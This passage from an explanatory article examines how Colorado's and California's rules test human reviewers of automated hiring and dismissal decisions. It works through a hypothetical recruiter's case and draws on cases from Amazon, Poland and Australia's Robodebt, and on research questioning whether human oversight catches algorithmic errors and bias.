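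According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, Standard 2 would make it easier for employers to escape the law. The department used that standard in its October draft, and the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

Standard 1 would have given employers a stronger reason to have reviewers judge cases before seeing the score. Judgements recorded in advance provide labels for retraining, and they are also good evidence that the reviewer decided independently. If the reviewer could see the score throughout, it is much harder to establish how far it influenced them, because even they may not know.

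Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the adopted text. If an employer reviews a tool's score, rank or recommendation about someone before or during a decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the reviewer independently analysed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. Evidence that the employer decided against the output also helps.

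The October draft had presumed influence only when the decision also matched the output. Crenshaw objected that this confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection has some merit. If a model is right in 90% of yes/no cases, a recruiter working alone is right in 85%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 78% of the time without either influencing the other. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the employer is much better placed than the applicant to know what its recruiter did.

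The adopted wording that Staney quotes doesn't require a match, so seeing the score is enough. A recruiter who agrees with the model for independent reasons still has to prove that they were independent, while disagreeing is already some proof of independence. This could encourage employers to collect disagreements, although an override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were good decisions.

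The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations have 60 days to fix a violation. Staney also notes that the rules have been adopted but aren't yet final.

### One recruiter under the Colorado test

Suppose Dana, a recruiter in Denver, has 300 applications for a payroll job. Software scores and ranks them. Dana opens the top 40, spends about three minutes on each and chooses eight people to interview.

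Because Dana saw the scores, the rules presume that they influenced the decisions. To rebut this, the employer would need evidence about how Dana worked:

| | Evidence that helps the employer | Evidence that hurts it |
|---|---|---|
| Other information | Notes on each résumé and work sample | A log showing that Dana read only the ranked list |
| Time per file | Three minutes | Fifteen seconds |
| Authority | Dana can interview anyone, whatever their rank | A manager must approve anyone outside the top 40 |
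| Expertise | Dana has hired payroll staff before | Dana doesn't know what the job involves |

The rules require "the time reasonably necessary" but don't specify how long that is. Three minutes may be enough for a short résumé but not for a portfolio of work. A record of time is also weak evidence of care, since participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent as long on the tables they misjudged as on those they got right. Notes that mention something specific in the file would be stronger evidence.

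A reviewer can also have authority in name only. If Dana may choose anyone but has to write a page of reasons for each applicant outside the top 40, Dana will probably choose fewer of them. The employer could still say Dana is free to disagree, so an investigator would need to know how hard it is for Dana to do so.

According to Staney, the adopted rules include a similar example, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The rules presume that the scores influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who just hires the top name on the list cannot rebut the presumption.

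Dana's case is harder because it falls between these two examples. The employer has a reasonable argument about the 32 people whose files Dana read and rejected, but not about the 260 whose files Dana never opened. The ranking alone decided those cases, and the statute expressly lists ranking and narrowing the options as ways a tool can affect an outcome. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips' commentary on the August draft, also concluded that hiring from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption.

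The employer should therefore expect to send explanations to at least those 260 people. If one of them asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and AI "may not assist". At 20 minutes per file, reviewing all 260 would take about 87 hours. If one in ten of them asked, the reviews would take less than nine hours.

The employer could also learn something about its model from these reviews, because someone would read files from below the cutoff. But the people who ask for a review are not a random sample, and strong applicants may be more likely to ask, so the employer couldn't use the reviews to estimate how many strong applicants it had missed.

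None of this evidence shows that Dana's decisions are better than the model's. Clerk A, whose overrides reduced the letting agency's accuracy from 90% to 89.5%, could pass the test with good notes and enough time. The test can identify a reviewer who does nothing, but it can't distinguish a good reviewer from a careful but mistaken one.

### What California requires of reviewers

Employers can more easily avoid California's privacy regulations, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, by adding a human reviewer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the regulations apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

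If Dana worked in California and met this standard, the regulations wouldn't apply to the 40 files Dana read, even if the scores had strongly influenced the choice. In Colorado, the employer would have to prove that the scores hadn't influenced it. California also exempts smaller businesses that don't handle much personal data, whereas Colorado's law has no minimum size. But California gives more rights to the people its regulations cover, who in many cases can opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

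A separate California law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with other information, such as the employee's work, a manager's evaluation or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

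Afterwards, the worker gets a written notice saying that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the law. In 2025, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that would have required telling workers about these systems in advance.

Requiring corroboration is stricter than requiring someone to look at the output, because a reviewer who finds no other evidence against the worker has to stop the dismissal. But the reviewer also has to look for support for a conclusion the system has already reached, which invites confirmation bias. Colorado's rules instead call for an independent analysis, which could support or contradict the system's conclusion.

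An Amazon warehouse in Baltimore shows how hard it may be to find independent support for a company's claim that people can override its automated decisions. SmarterArticles quotes a 2018 letter from Amazon's lawyer, which said the company's system tracked workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff, and Amazon dismissed roughly 300 people for inefficiency in just over a year.

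The system counted the minutes when a worker's scanner was idle. A supervisor reviewing such a dismissal might find a poor evaluation in the worker's file. If another manager based that evaluation on the same scanner data, it adds no new evidence. Treating it as separate evidence would repeat the mistake of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study, who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. A conversation with the worker, however, might reveal that the scanner was broken.

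### Polish counsellors who rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on facts such as age, education and work history. The category determined what kind of help they could get. Counsellors had the authority to change the category, but reports on the system often put the share of cases in which they did so at just 0.58%.

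A low override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. If counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, they fixed at most 58 mistakes in every 10,000 profiles. If the algorithm had put only 5% of people in the wrong category, at least 88% of its mistakes would have remained. A low rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because the model may usually be right.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for the EU's own institutions, explains in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) why the counsellors had so little effect. They had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the system presented its output made it hard to judge whether the output suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

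These are mostly failures of the employment offices rather than of the counsellors' judgement. The Polish system would do badly on every part of Colorado's test, which suggests that the test covers the right things. But a formal right to override can look the same on paper whether an office encourages overrides or forbids them.

TechDispatch describes another case in which reviewers had the authority to review decisions properly but not the motive. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many approved them without a proper review because they had targets for the number of notices and not for their accuracy. The factors Staney quotes from Colorado's test cover a reviewer's time, knowledge and authority, but not pay or targets.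 The Chinese lender's experience suggests that such incentives can change how well the same people decide.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

The Robodebt and Polish cases are two of many in TechDispatch, which sets out twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two of these are that a decision isn't automated as long as a person supervises the system, and that oversight can make up for a system's faults. TechDispatch proposes a "presumption of automation by default", under which an organisation whose reviewers rely heavily on recommendations should take the same precautions as if the system were deciding alone. This resembles Colorado's presumption, but it is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

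An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight stops AI systems from discriminating, which is one of the main hopes for it. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI that discriminated or one designed to be fair. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

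These participants worked in the relevant professions, so the result is harder to dismiss than Wilson and colleagues' similar finding with online volunteers. Bias is hard to see in one application at a time, so the participants may have missed it even if they were paying attention and disapproved of discrimination. An employer that wants to detect bias needs to compare the tool's recommendations for different groups, because reviewing individual files can't replace that comparison.

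Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies government algorithms and their regulation, makes the broadest case against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 policies, Green argues that they depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests they mostly can't do. Worse, in Green's view, the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

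Green would make the agency justify the algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the tool suits the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal.

People can sometimes do what Green doubts. Allegheny County's hotline workers made up for many wrong scores, but they had their own evidence about each family, so their success supports oversight only where reviewers have such evidence. TechDispatch draws a similar conclusion from research by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that oversight works only if reviewers can intervene, have the information they need, are free to disagree and want to reduce the risks. An organisation can arrange most of these conditions, but the cost may cancel out much of the saving from using the model.

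Crootof and colleagues, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that human review can serve purposes other than accuracy, such as treating someone with dignity or taking responsibility for the decision. A rejected tenant may want someone to hear why they missed payments, even if the answer is still no. That is a good reason for a right to appeal, but a much weaker defence of a reviewer who never meets applicants and spends a few seconds on each file.

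Colorado's rules address part of Green's criticism by making the employer prove that a review took place, but they don't require evidence that the review works. An employer could get that evidence from a blind check of a random sample of decisions, like the letting agency's.
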